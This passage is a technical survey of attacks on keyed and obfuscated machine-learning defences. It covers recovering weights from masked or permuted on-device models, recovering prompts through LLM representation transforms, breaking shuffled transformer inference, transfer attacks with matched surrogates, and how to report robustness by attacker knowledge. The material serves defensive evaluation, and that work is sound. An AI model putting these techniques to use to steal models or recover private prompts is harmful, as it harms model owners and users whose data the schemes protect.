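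The attacker needs a transform trained by the same recipe and must be able to run it on chosen inputs. The optional random noise was off during the test. Roopa and Roopa did not test the final transform against an attacker who only observes ordinary traffic. They tried such an attack once, on a smaller pilot model, and recovered nothing. They still expect it to be possible, because the tokens that still decode correctly reveal their own displacements. Several of the transforms shared a random seed or a parent, so transfer between fully independent training runs could be weaker. The data and trained transforms are not public.

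This transform has no key. In *OSNIP*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a similar one that takes a secret user key as a second input, and they penalise it if two keys give outputs that are too close together. According to Roopa and Roopa, the OSNIP tests found 100% attack success without a key, 0% when the attacker had the wrong key and 100% with the right one. These results cover the two extremes of key knowledge, but do not show whether displacements under different keys share a subspace, which an attacker could estimate by running the transform with invented keys.

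### Masked weights on a user's device

A company that ships a model to customers' devices may want to stop the customers from copying it. It could run the whole model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the device's owner cannot inspect, but this is slow. Many designs therefore disguise the weights and let the ordinary graphics processor do most of the arithmetic, so that the protected area holds only the secrets needed to correct the results.

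Companies tend to fine-tune public models, so attackers trying to undo the transform often have a public model with similar weights to compare against. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes an attack on one weight-hiding scheme that removes the mask from the weights, then assigns each filter to the position of the most similar filter in the public model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) cites two later attacks on permuted and scaled weights that also rely on the weights' similarity to a public model.

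A scheme called ArrowCloak tries to prevent this matching. It changes each column $w_i$ of a weight matrix to

$$p_iw_i+q_iv$$

and then permutes the columns. The scales $p_i$ and mask amounts $q_i$ vary by column, but every column in the matrix gets the same mask direction $v$. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, exploit this repetition. They find the direction that accounts for most of the variation between columns, remove it from both the disguised and the public weights, and pair up the columns that then point the same way. Finally, they fit the scales and mask amounts to reconstruct the weights.

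The attack recovered 99.92% to 100% of the column positions across six models and tasks, without querying the victim model. On the classification tasks, the reconstructed models agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

Liu and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated mask direction:

$$\sin^2\theta\le\frac{2\delta}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ measures the strength of the mask and $\delta$ the strength of everything else in the matrix. If $\lambda$ is 200 times $\delta$, the error is at most 5.7°. A stronger mask hides each column better but makes the shared direction easier to find.

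Adding mask directions protected the model but not the permutation. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of directions from 64 to 512 on a two-class sentiment classifier, the attack still recovered 99.98% of the column positions, but the reconstructed model's agreement with the original fell from 95.53% to 48.05%, about chance. The attacker can match columns using only the directions that the mask leaves unchanged, but needs the company's fine-tuning in every direction to copy the model. Inside the mask's subspace, the attacker's fit returns the public weights, so it misses the fine-tuning there. A nearly perfect estimate of one part of a secret can therefore be of little use if the attacker's goal depends on another part.

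*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows that reused randomness can also expose permutations in a related design, which builds its masking noise from a fixed set of vectors to save time. An attacker can use this repetition to recover both secret permutations in each layer, one layer at a time, and unlock the full model.

### Keyed channel reparameterization

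An attacker may want to damage a model instead of copying it. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) considers an attacker who alters a stored image classifier before it loads. One of the paper's protections, keyed channel reparameterization, is meant to hide which channels are most sensitive to tampering. It uses a key to reorder and rescale the channels in each layer, then adjusts the neighbouring layers so that the network still computes the same function.

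The channels in a 64-channel layer can be ordered in more than $10^{89}$ ways. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that channel statistics, such as those stored in normalisation layers, may still reveal coarse groups of channels. These statistics do not reveal the original order within each group, but an attacker who wants to damage a sensitive group may not need it.

The attacker may not need the groups. Duan and colleagues allow the attacker to compute gradients on the deployed model, and reordering the channels reorders those gradients without changing which channels are most sensitive. A permutation alone therefore protects only against an attacker who relies on a list of sensitive channels from another copy of the model. Rescaling can protect more, because it changes the sizes of the weights and their gradients.

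The full defence also protects the stored weights with an error-correcting code and averages predictions over random noise. Duan and colleagues tested it with attacks adapted to individual components, then with joint attacks adapted to several at once. The table gives the share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet32 misclassified after tampering.

| What the attacker changes | No defence | Adapted attack | Joint attack |
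|---|---|---|---|
| A few selected bits | 82.28% | 40.12% | 48.13% |
| Whole channels | 93.41% | 51.02% | 60.47% |
| Many weights by small amounts | 20.35% | 5.42% | 9.76% |

The defence reduced attack success in every case, but attacks on whole channels still succeeded more than half the time. Across all the main datasets and networks, the joint version of this attack had a success rate 7.97 to 10.81 percentage points higher than the adapted version. Duan and colleagues suggest that partial recovery of the channel groups explains the increase. However, the adapted attack already inferred groups from normalisation statistics. The joint version mainly added averaging of gradients over the defence's random noise, which is a more likely explanation.

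These tests do not include an attacker who has the key. In the closest comparison, removing the reparameterization raised the success of a standard attack on whole channels from 18.4% to 67.6%. Since reordering cannot hide sensitive channels from an attacker with the deployed model's gradients, this gain may come from the rescaling or from how the test selected channels. Testing reordering and rescaling separately would show which explanation is right.

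### Medical images with the key secret and compromised

In *Keyed Nonlinear Transform*, Lee and Kim (2026) report results both with and without a secret key. In their setting, a hospital runs the first part of an image classifier and sends the features to a cloud server, which finishes the diagnosis. The server is the attacker and tries to re-identify patients. The key determines both the order of the 49 positions in the feature map and the random weights of two small network layers that transform the features.

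With the key secret, the server compares pairs of transformed images and guesses which pairs show the same patient. Lee and Kim measure this with AUC, the probability that a same-patient pair looks more alike than a different-patient pair, so 0.5 is chance. The transform reduced the AUC from 0.635 to 0.586 on chest X-rays. When the layers' random weights were public, the AUC was 0.590, and the difference from 0.586 was within the variation between keys. Nearly all of the protection on this test therefore came from the transform itself rather than its secrecy. The server can compare two images put through the same transform without knowing the transform.

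When the key is compromised, the attacker tries to reverse the transform and recover the original features. Lee and Kim count how often the recovered features lead to the correct match.

| Attack with the key | Values kept per position | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic inversion, linear version of the transform | 512 | 100% |
| Algebraic inversion | 512 | 0.1% |
| Gradient search | 512 | 99.8% |
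| Gradient search | 256 | 71.9% |
| Gradient search | 128 | 28.8% |

Gradient search defeated the transform in about 15 seconds per image, but a report that included only algebraic inversion would have made it look safe even with a leaked key. Keeping fewer values helped because the transform then permanently discards information, but it also reduced diagnostic performance. The classifier's AUC on chest X-rays was 0.759 with no transform, 0.749 with 512 values, and 0.717 with 128 values.

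The 99.8% probably measures whether recovered features match the original features of the same image. It cannot be the share of patients re-identified from a different X-ray, because even matching on the original features identified the right patient only 1.3% of the time in a gallery of 500, and the transform reduced this to 0.5%. To show how a leaked key affects patients, Lee and Kim would need to run the 500-patient test on the recovered features. Perfect recovery would bring the result back to 1.3%.

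### Why counting keys overstates protection

*PermLLM* (2024) describes a system for querying a language model without revealing the prompt. The system shuffles intermediate values, and the paper makes the usual argument from the number of possible keys, noting that a model with at least 32 attention heads allows more than $2^{117}$ orders. The count is correct but, as with pixel shuffling, it applies only to an attacker who searches blindly for the exact order.

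An attacker can often test parts of a permutation separately. A weight matrix with 768 columns has about $10^{1884}$ possible column orders, but Liu and colleagues' method would compare each disguised column with each public one, which takes only about 590,000 comparisons. It would then find the best overall pairing in a number of steps proportional to $768^3$ (about 450 million), and a computer can easily do both.

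Drawing a new permutation for every query does not necessarily prevent such matching. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attacker who sends the same prompt repeatedly. Rounding differences make the internal values vary slightly, but the values stay similar enough for the attacker to line up the differently shuffled copies. The attacker can then solve for the weights without knowing the original order. For a model of width 768, this takes at least 3,072 queries.

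ArrowCloak's designers tried to base its security on the hardness of Learning with Errors, a standard problem in cryptography. Liu and colleagues point out that the argument runs in the wrong direction. It rewrites weight recovery to resemble Learning with Errors, but it needed to show that anyone who could recover the weights could also solve Learning with Errors. The rewritten problem also lacks the independent random quantities that the standard problem requires.

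Using key counts to measure security also means treating every wrong key as equally useless. With the Decoder Gradient Shields, knowing only that the secret reverses the sign may give the attacker most of the gradient's direction. In the Qwen transform, 64 directions were enough to read every prompt in the test set, although the transform has 55.6 million parameters. Coarse knowledge worked because it included the only property of the secret the attack needed.

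Groups can be useful for the same reason. Suppose an attacker sorts 64 channels into eight groups of eight but learns nothing about the order within them. The attacker already has enough information to damage any channel in a sensitive group. Restoring the exact original order would still require finding the order within every group, and about $10^{37}$ possibilities remain, far too many to search.

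## Comparisons across many models and attacks

An attacker may know only whether the target has a defence, which is even coarser knowledge than a rough grouping of channels. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum measured how much this knowledge helps, using nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. The defended classifiers came from the RobustBench leaderboard, where attackers have full access to the models, so the classifiers' robustness does not depend on a secret. The study therefore varies whether the attacker knows that a defence exists (roughly levels 0 and 1), not the accuracy of an estimated transform.

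### Matching the surrogate to the target

Fenaux and colleagues (AAMAS 2026) used 18 of the models as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. They attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and 5,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255. The attacker never queried the target. They ran each attack on undefended surrogates and on three defended ones: the least robust, the median and the most robust of those available. The table gives the average loss of accuracy they reported, in percentage points.

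| Target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| Defended, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| Undefended, ImageNet | 33.3 | 7.1 |
| Defended, ImageNet | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Attacks did more damage when the surrogate matched the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, using a defended surrogate roughly tripled the loss. When the attacker wrongly assumed a defence, the loss on undefended ImageNet models fell from 33.3 points to 7.1.

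A real attacker would use the best attack, not the average one. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, the best attack lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.2 with a defended one. Designers of transfer attacks usually test them only with undefended surrogates, so their results can understate the danger to defended models by a factor of almost four. Having a defence still mattered far more than hiding it, since defended targets kept about 70% accuracy under the stronger of these attacks, while the best attack on undefended targets left less than 2%.

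One of the nine attacks, LGV, makes wrong guesses look less harmful than they are. It continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking, and Fenaux and colleagues suspected that this removes the surrogate's robustness. *RobustBlack*, a benchmark of black-box attacks on ImageNet defences, confirms this. Ten copies of a robust network had 0% robust accuracy after LGV's extra training, compared with an average of 51.54% for ten copies modified by a different attack. LGV's "defended" surrogate is therefore undefended when the attack begins. Without LGV, the average loss from using a defended surrogate on undefended targets falls from 19.3 points to about 12.5 on CIFAR-10, and from 7.1 to about 4.4 on ImageNet.

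*RobustBlack* found the same pattern with newer defences. It ran eleven attacks, two of which also query the target, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Against four robust targets, switching to robust surrogates raised the average success rate from about 1.5% to about 8%. Against an undefended ResNet-50, the same switch lowered the rate by 35.19 points, from about 60% to 25%. Gradient alignment may explain this. Over 1,000 images, the robust targets' gradients aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of undefended ones, even when the architectures were very different.

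The choice of surrogate can also reverse the ranking of two defences. One of *RobustBlack*'s targets combines a robust network with an undefended one, and another is a single robust network called Swin-L. Using only undefended surrogates, the BASES attack succeeded on 4.77% of images against the combination and 1.26% against Swin-L, so Swin-L looked clearly more robust. With robust surrogates added, it succeeded on 11.77% against the combination and 12.55% against Swin-L, which put the combination slightly ahead. The combination's undefended network probably made it more vulnerable to attacks from undefended surrogates.

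### A surrogate that works on both kinds of target

Attackers may not need to know whether the target has a defence if one surrogate works well either way. *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) found such surrogates. It built ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures, then used eight small models to attack sixteen larger ones on 2,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the accuracy lost in percentage points, calculated from the study's averages and the targets' accuracy on clean images.

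| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| Adversarially trained | 16.2 | 51.2 |

*Defense That Attacks* emphasises that robust models are most vulnerable to each other, but attacks from its robust surrogates removed almost the same amount of accuracy from robust and ordinary targets. The claim is based on accuracy after the attack, which was 13.16% for robust targets and 26.58% for ordinary ones. The robust targets were already about 14 points less accurate before the attack.

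This result conflicts with the other two studies, in which robust surrogates did badly against undefended targets. The training and attack budgets probably explain the difference. *Defense That Attacks* trained its robust models against perturbations of only 2/255 and attacked with 16/255, four times the ImageNet budget in the other studies. Zhang and colleagues also found that light adversarial training improves a surrogate and heavier training makes it worse. An attacker who does not know whether the target is defended could therefore use a surrogate with light adversarial training, at least when the attack budget is large.

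The best choice of surrogate can change again if the attacker knows that the target is undefended and which architecture family it belongs to, because an ordinary surrogate from that family can work better than an adversarially trained one. Attacks built on an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of the larger, ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.45%, while those built on an adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it to 11.95%. For two networks of the EfficientNet family, the corresponding accuracies were 14.35% and 22.90%.

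### Two games about disclosure

Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much an attacker gains from knowing whether the target has a defence. The defender chooses a defended or an undefended target, and the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended surrogate. The attacker tries to maximise the target's error rate, and the defender tries to minimise it. They choose simultaneously in one version of the game, and in the other the attacker sees the defender's choice first.

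The table gives the target's error rate on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, an attack that steadies each step by using gradients from nearby images.

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the attacker can see whether the model is defended, the defender should defend it. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. If both sides choose simultaneously, neither has a single best option, so both should randomise. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its probabilities, the defender leaves the model undefended 21.53% of the time and the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time. The expected error rate is then 36.07%, which is 0.34 percentage points lower than when the attacker can see the defender's choice.

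The gains from other attacks were similarly small. Fenaux and colleagues report average gains of 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet, but these include only the attacks with a gain above zero. Over all nine attacks, the averages are about 0.25 and 0.22. If the attacker can also choose among the nine attacks, the gain is zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet, or nine images out of 5,000. Such small differences are also uncertain because they come from averages over different groups of models and have no error bars.

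### Why a large effect has a small value

A mismatched surrogate can make an attack several times weaker, yet knowing the defender's choice is worth only a fraction of a point. The two results are compatible because a sensible attacker rarely makes an expensive mistake. Write $E_{st}$ for the error rate with surrogate $s$ and target $t$, where $u$ means undefended and $d$ means defended. When both sides randomise, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate with probability

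$$p=\frac{E_{dd}-E_{du}}{E_{uu}-E_{ud}-E_{du}+E_{dd}}=\frac{1.57}{29.72}\approx 5.28\%.$$

The gain from seeing the choice is this probability times the cost of using the wrong surrogate on a defended target:

$$p\,(E_{dd}-E_{ud})=0.0528\times 6.40\approx 0.34.$$

An attacker who doesn't know whether the model has a defence can guess that it does and will usually be right, because leaving a model undefended is so risky.

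The defender has a reason to risk leaving a model undefended because, against a defended surrogate, an undefended ImageNet model's error rate is 1.57 points lower than a defended one's. This difference, the numerator, comes entirely from the undefended models' higher clean accuracy. They misclassified 24.22% of clean images, while the defended models misclassified 28.34%, a difference of 4.12 points. The attack itself added 2.55 points more error to the undefended models than to the defended ones. If defending a model reduced its clean accuracy by less than 2.55 points, and the attack's effects stayed the same, the defender should always defend, and the attacker would gain nothing from being told whether the model is defended. *RobustBlack* argues that very large models and heavy data augmentation already allow strong adversarial training without a loss of clean accuracy.

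### The case for concealment

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding whether a model has a defence benefits the defender, but their figures give little support for this as practical advice. Secrecy does not help a defender who always uses a defence, because the attacker can expect this and use a defended surrogate anyway. The defender gains only by sometimes deploying an undefended model.

That strategy can easily backfire. In the VNI-FGSM example on ImageNet, randomising lowers the error rate from 36.41% to 36.07% against attackers with defended surrogates, but raises it from 30.01% to 36.07% against attackers with undefended ones. The defender benefits only if fewer than 5.28% of attackers use undefended surrogates, which seems unlikely because published attacks mostly rely on them. The game also leaves out attackers who have stolen the weights or can query the system. Fenaux and colleagues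 exclude them because a company can guard its weights and limit queries, but an attacker who got past those protections would find an undefended model about a fifth of the time.

The defender's choice may also be hard to hide. If the defender picks one model and keeps it, an attacker could send it 50 ImageNet photographs altered with Admix, another of the nine attacks, using undefended surrogates. On average, an undefended target would misclassify about 36 of them and a defended one about 15. Individual models vary, but a few dozen attempts would often reveal whether the target was defended. The defender could prevent this by choosing again for every image, but would then have to keep both models running.

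A defender can publish its *policy* without being worse off. In Fenaux and colleagues' second game, the defender can commit only to always defending or never defending. If it could instead announce that it leaves the model undefended 21.53% of the time, and keep each random draw secret, the error rate would be 36.07%, the same as in the simultaneous game. This follows from the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. The defender needs to hide only the draw, as Kerckhoffs's principle would suggest.

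Concealment can be worth much more when the defender's options are equally good. Suppose a defender has $N$ networks that differ only in their keys, and an attack built for one key causes an error rate of $E_{\text{match}}$ on its own network and $E_{\text{miss}}$ on the others. If the defender picks a network at random and the attacker has to guess which, hiding the choice reduces the expected error rate by

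$$\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\big(E_{\text{match}}-E_{\text{miss}}\big).$$

With ten keys, the defender keeps 90% of the benefit of a mismatch, so the small values in the disclosure games do not show that a secret key is useless. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing several defences would help more than mixing a defended model with an undefended one, especially if attacks on one defence transfer poorly to the others. Earlier keyed defences often did not meet this condition, because an attacker could find a perturbation that worked without the right key.

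### Why some attackers cannot be ranked

Many pairs of attackers cannot be naturally ranked from weaker to stronger. *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum's 2024 survey of adversary knowledge, gives a formal way to compare them. It describes everything an attacker can learn as the output of *information oracles*. An oracle is an imaginary device that takes a query and returns information, such as the model's weights, a sample of training data or the label for an image. It can also track how many queries the attacker has left.

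Oracle $O_1$ dominates oracle $O_2$ if an efficient procedure $f$ can always turn the first oracle's answer into the second's:

$$f\big(O_1(x)\big)=O_2(x)\quad\text{for every input } x.$$

An oracle that returns scores dominates one that returns labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. The reverse is not true, because two models can give the same label with different scores. When the answers are lists of possibilities, a shorter list dominates any longer list that contains it.

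The result is a partial order, in which only some pairs have a stronger member. Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply it separately to four categories of information.

| Category | A pair with an order (stronger first) | A pair without one |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Scores; labels | Scores without the architecture; the architecture without scores |
| Data | Training data plus other images; training data alone | Training data; different images from the same source |
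| Training | The full training procedure; only the loss function | Only the loss function; only the optimiser |
| Defence | The defence with its parameters; the defence without them | Two lists of possible defences, neither containing the other |

Comparisons across categories are even harder. An attacker with the weights but no data and one with the training data but no weights each have information that the other cannot work out, so neither is strictly stronger, and an experiment may favour either one.

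In *RobustBlack*'s results, the ranking of two attackers depends on the target model. Against an adversarially trained ResNet18, Square Attack, with 1,000 queries per image and no surrogate, succeeded on 20.58% of images, while the best attack using a robust surrogate and no queries succeeded on 14.40%. Against ConvNeXt-L, a more robust network, Square Attack succeeded on 8.56% and the best surrogate attack on 9.74%.

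Dominance also does not guarantee that a particular attack will perform better, because attacks differ in how well they use information. The survey compares two attacks, A³ and SSAH, on the same adversarially trained network. Both attackers had the network's weights and extra data from the same source, but the A³ attacker also knew the loss function used in training. A³ raised the network's error rate from 15.08% to 46.99%, while SSAH raised it to only 21.32%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that knowing the loss function explains such a large gap, and think it more likely that SSAH uses its information poorly.

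### Training information in place of the weights

Fenaux and Kerschbaum used their categories to compare results from 20 recent papers, which they selected from 83 for quality and relevance. They concluded that knowing how the defender trained a model, and on what data, can largely make up for not having the model itself, because the attacker can use this information to train good surrogates. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, the best transfer attack in the survey produced an error rate of 92.62%, only 7.3 points below the best attack with access to the model's weights.

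A comparison within one attack method, AEG, supports this. AEG reached an 87.0% error rate on a ResNet-18 when the attacker knew the exact architecture but had only data similar to the training set. It reached 97.3% when the attacker had the actual training data but only a list of possible architectures. In both cases the attacker knew the loss function and the optimiser. Each attacker knew something the other did not, but the training data seems to have been more useful than the exact architecture. The survey could not check whether the two target networks were equally accurate before the attack.

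The comparisons between papers are less reliable, because attack budgets differed and some papers did not state them. The survey gives an error rate of 93.48% for BIA, a transfer attack, on undefended ImageNet models with a budget of about 10/255. In the later 181-model study, BIA had an error rate of 50.54% with a budget of 4/255, and the targets had misclassified 24.22% of the images before the attack. The sets of targets also differed, but the larger budget may explain much of the apparent strength of BIA's training information.

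The evidence for defended models is weaker. The survey lists an average error rate of 47.52% for AEG on five defended CIFAR-10 networks, although the five individual results average 42.52%. Even the lower figure is about the same as the survey's averages for attacks that used the model's weights (42.13% and 41.70%), but AEG faced different, mostly weaker defences. On the one network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, AEG raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. That 8.7-point increase is close to the 8.1 points in the 181-model study for defended surrogates against defended CIFAR-10 targets. Knowing how a model was trained therefore seems to substitute fairly well for knowing its weights when the model is undefended, but much less well when it is strongly defended.

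### Lists of candidates and close estimates

None of the attacks in the survey used information about a defence, so the survey's comparisons do not measure how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. The survey's defence category has three grades: a list of possible defences, the correct defence without its exact parameters, and the correct defence with them. These correspond roughly to knowledge levels 1, 2 and 4. Level 3, a partial estimate, fits less easily because the framework records which possibilities remain, not how similar they are.

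Suppose two attackers have each narrowed a secret permutation down to a list of a million candidates. The first attacker's candidates all agree on 90% of the positions, while the second's have almost nothing in common. If neither list contains the other, the partial order does not rank the two attackers. But in the linear model, the first attacker has about 90% of the benefit of knowing the exact permutation, and the second may have almost none. The large comparisons of surrogates cannot rank them either, because they vary whether a surrogate has a defence, or how strong that defence is, but never how close an estimated transform is to the real one.

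## How to report robustness at each level of knowledge

Most guidance on testing defences focuses on attackers who know the whole system and covers secrets only briefly. Carlini and colleagues require that a secret be replaceable and impossible to extract, and they expect the defender to justify keeping it. In their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues say the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be allowed to query the system. Neither AprilPyone and Kiya's first paper nor the tests of LINAC by Rusu and colleagues met this minimum, because the attacker could not query the live system.

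*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) classifies attackers by what they know about the training data, the features the classifier reads, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows all four. A limited-knowledge attacker typically knows the features and the algorithm, and trains a surrogate on similar data. A zero-knowledge attacker works from queries, but still knows what task the system performs and what kinds of change might affect it. Hidden transforms fit this scheme badly because the transform determines the features. Someone who has stolen the data, the algorithm and the weights can still lack knowledge of the features, which even a limited-knowledge attacker usually has.

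The 2025 taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) calls authoritative, uses the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box. These categories are broad, so a defender who uses them still has to say who has the key.

Biggio and Roli also recommend security evaluation curves, which plot a classifier's accuracy as the attack grows stronger, for example as the perturbation budget rises. In their illustration with two classifiers, the one that is more accurate without an attack becomes the less accurate one as the perturbation grows. They advise testers to vary both the attacker's strength and knowledge.

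### Tests that look stronger than they are

An attacker with full knowledge can still use a weak attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences that claimed white-box robustness, and used known techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of every one. Nearly all the designers had tried attacks adapted to their own defence. Some had reused an attack on an earlier defence unchanged. Others had maximised a loss function whose highest value did not guarantee a wrong answer, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the work of adapting attacks to a defence, because no single attack would have beaten all thirteen. At every level of knowledge, robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

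Measured robustness also depends on the software used to run the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on nine networks and gives each attack the same number of forward and backward passes. For each network, it combines the best results of all the attacks into one curve of accuracy against budget, then scores each attack by how close its own curve comes. APGD, a self-tuning version of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A tester using the second library would have overestimated robustness, whatever the attacker knew about the defence.

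An ordinary test set may also contain few of the inputs on which a defence is weakest. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, create such inputs. They pick training images that seem to lie close to a decision boundary, relabel each one as the most likely wrong class, and train the defended network on these canaries. The auditor then looks for a small perturbation that makes the network return the original label.

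In one test, they turned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images into canaries and trained a network with Mądry and colleagues' method. At a budget of 8/255, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images, while the auditor recovered the original label for 91.10% of the canaries whose false label the network had learned. Across three defences with robust accuracy from about 50% to 53%, the recovery rate ranged from 64% to 91%.

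The 91.10% was measured on canaries, which are hard cases with wrong labels, so it does not mean that an attacker could fool the network on 91% of images. Pushing a network back towards a label that fits the picture should be easier than pushing it away from one. The method is more useful for comparing networks. A designer could plant the same canaries in several networks that differ only in their keys, then compare how large a perturbation the auditor needs with and without the key. Jung and Szyller tested only attackers with full access, but say that the method could also work with black-box attackers. The canaries belong in a test copy, since clean accuracy was 81.16% with them and 84.22% without.

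*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys perturbations that image owners add to their own pictures to block face recognition or unauthorised training. It grades each method separately on the access its designers assumed, the countermeasures it has survived, and the maturity of the evidence, from laboratory tests to sustained use. Most of these methods have mainly faced static or weakly adaptive opponents. Separate grades would also suit reports on keyed classifiers, because a tester can give the attacker extensive access, such as stolen weights, and then run an attack that makes little use of it.

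### Whether a secret key should count

Some researchers would report only how a defence performs once the attacker has every detail. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against weaker ones, but the reverse does not hold. Schwinn and colleagues add that white-box attacks give the most accurate measurement because they are the strongest, and that if a system relies on obscurity, the whole system is at risk once the secret is out. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) objects on practical grounds that a system may look more secure against a less informed attacker, but this security depends on secrets that may not be practical to keep.

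Past failures support this view. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 detector of malicious PDF files. Its designers' most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files, and they suggested that the classifier hid the true features behind a nonlinear transformation that was hard to invert. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and they later used a gradient attack to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable.

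The argument for a separate claim comes from cryptography. A cipher gives no protection against someone who has the key, but nobody considers this a defect, because people can realistically keep a short key secret. Rusu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to LINAC. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers may reasonably want to know how well the classifier works while the key is secret, and a figure for attackers who have the key doesn't measure this.

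But the analogy with ciphers has limits. Cryptographers trust a key because years of public attacks, or a proof based on a well-studied hard problem, indicate that attackers can do little without it. Keyed image classifiers have no comparable support, and attackers have often beaten them without recovering the key. A claim that depends on the key is legitimate only if the tester gives the attacker everything else, including queries to the classifier running with the real key, a condition that LINAC's tests do not meet.

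A defender should publish robustness both with the key secret and with it disclosed. The disclosed-key figure shows how much protection would remain after a leak, and the difference between the two figures shows how much the key contributes. If there is room for only one, it should be the disclosed-key figure, because it also applies to every attacker who knows less.

### Setting up the table

A robustness report should start with a claim that a test could refute. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. A keyed defence needs a longer claim, such as that it classifies at least 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, with a budget of 8/255, against anyone who has the weights, the training data and 10,000 queries per image but not the key. The report should also state the clean accuracy,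 the attacker's goal and the denominator of every success rate.

The next step is to draw up a table with one row per knowledge level, or several if the tester varies the attacker's access within a level. Each row should state whether the attacker has the weights, the training data and access to the live system. Some combinations of knowledge and access cannot occur. For example, LINAC's classifier expects 256 numbers per pixel, so an attacker who has its weights would know that it doesn't take ordinary images.

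The level should describe what the attacker knows at the start. An attacker who begins at level 2 and learns an approximate transform from stolen weights stays in the level 2 row, because anyone with the same knowledge and access could learn it too. Level 3 is for information from another source, such as a leaked part of a permutation.

### Counting the images that survive

An attack is valid in a row if it needs no more knowledge or access than the row grants. Let $\mathcal A_r$ be the set of attacks valid in row $r$, including the option of leaving the image unchanged, and let $a(x_i)$ be the image that attack $a$ produces within the budget. The robust accuracy for the row is

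$$R_r=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\in\mathcal A_r}\mathbb 1\big[f(t(a(x_i)))=y_i\big].$$

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the system classifies it correctly under every valid attack. All attacks from one row carry over to any row with more knowledge and at least as much access, so robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the attacker gains either. Attacks do not carry over between rows that cannot be ranked, such as one with the weights but no queries and one with queries but no weights.

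Both Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend counting image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. When Rusu and colleagues attacked LINAC through a learned substitute for its transform, the strongest of their four attacks left 44.05% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$, but the model classified only 35.32% of images correctly under all four. AutoAttack alone left 68.34%, so a tester who ran only this standard suite would have reported nearly twice the combined figure.

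This count assumes that the attacker can submit all 92 altered versions of each photograph, one for each combination of 23 surrogates and four attacks. An attacker with one attempt has to choose a version without knowing which will work, so the report should also give the result of the best single attack and the number of attempts used for the combined figure.

If the transform is drawn at random for each query, a few of 100 candidate perturbations may succeed only because of favourable draws. Reporting the best candidate's score on those same draws can therefore overstate the attack's success rate. The tester should choose a perturbation using one set of draws and score it on new ones.

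### When a better-informed attacker does worse

Each row includes the attacks from rows where the attacker knows less, so the finished table can never show an attacker doing worse with more knowledge. This is correct, but it can hide a weak attack. Before combining the results, the tester should therefore compare each row's new attacks with the ones it inherits. If the new attacks succeed less often, the tester should assume they are weak and try to improve them.

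Athalye and colleagues used this kind of evidence against a network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training. The designers' attack, which had full access to the network, reduced accuracy to 80% at a budget of 0.031. Perturbations from a different adversarially trained network reduced it to 67% without using the target's gradients. This suggested that the encoding was making the gradients unreliable, and an attack using a differentiable substitute for the encoding reduced accuracy to 30%.

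The same comparison would have raised doubts about block-wise shuffling. In AprilPyone and Kiya's first paper, none of the adaptive attacks that had to guess the key succeeded on more than about 5% of correctly classified images. Rusu and colleagues trained their own classifier with this defence and reduced its accuracy to 27.72% using perturbations from an adversarially trained network, an attack that required no knowledge of the shuffle.

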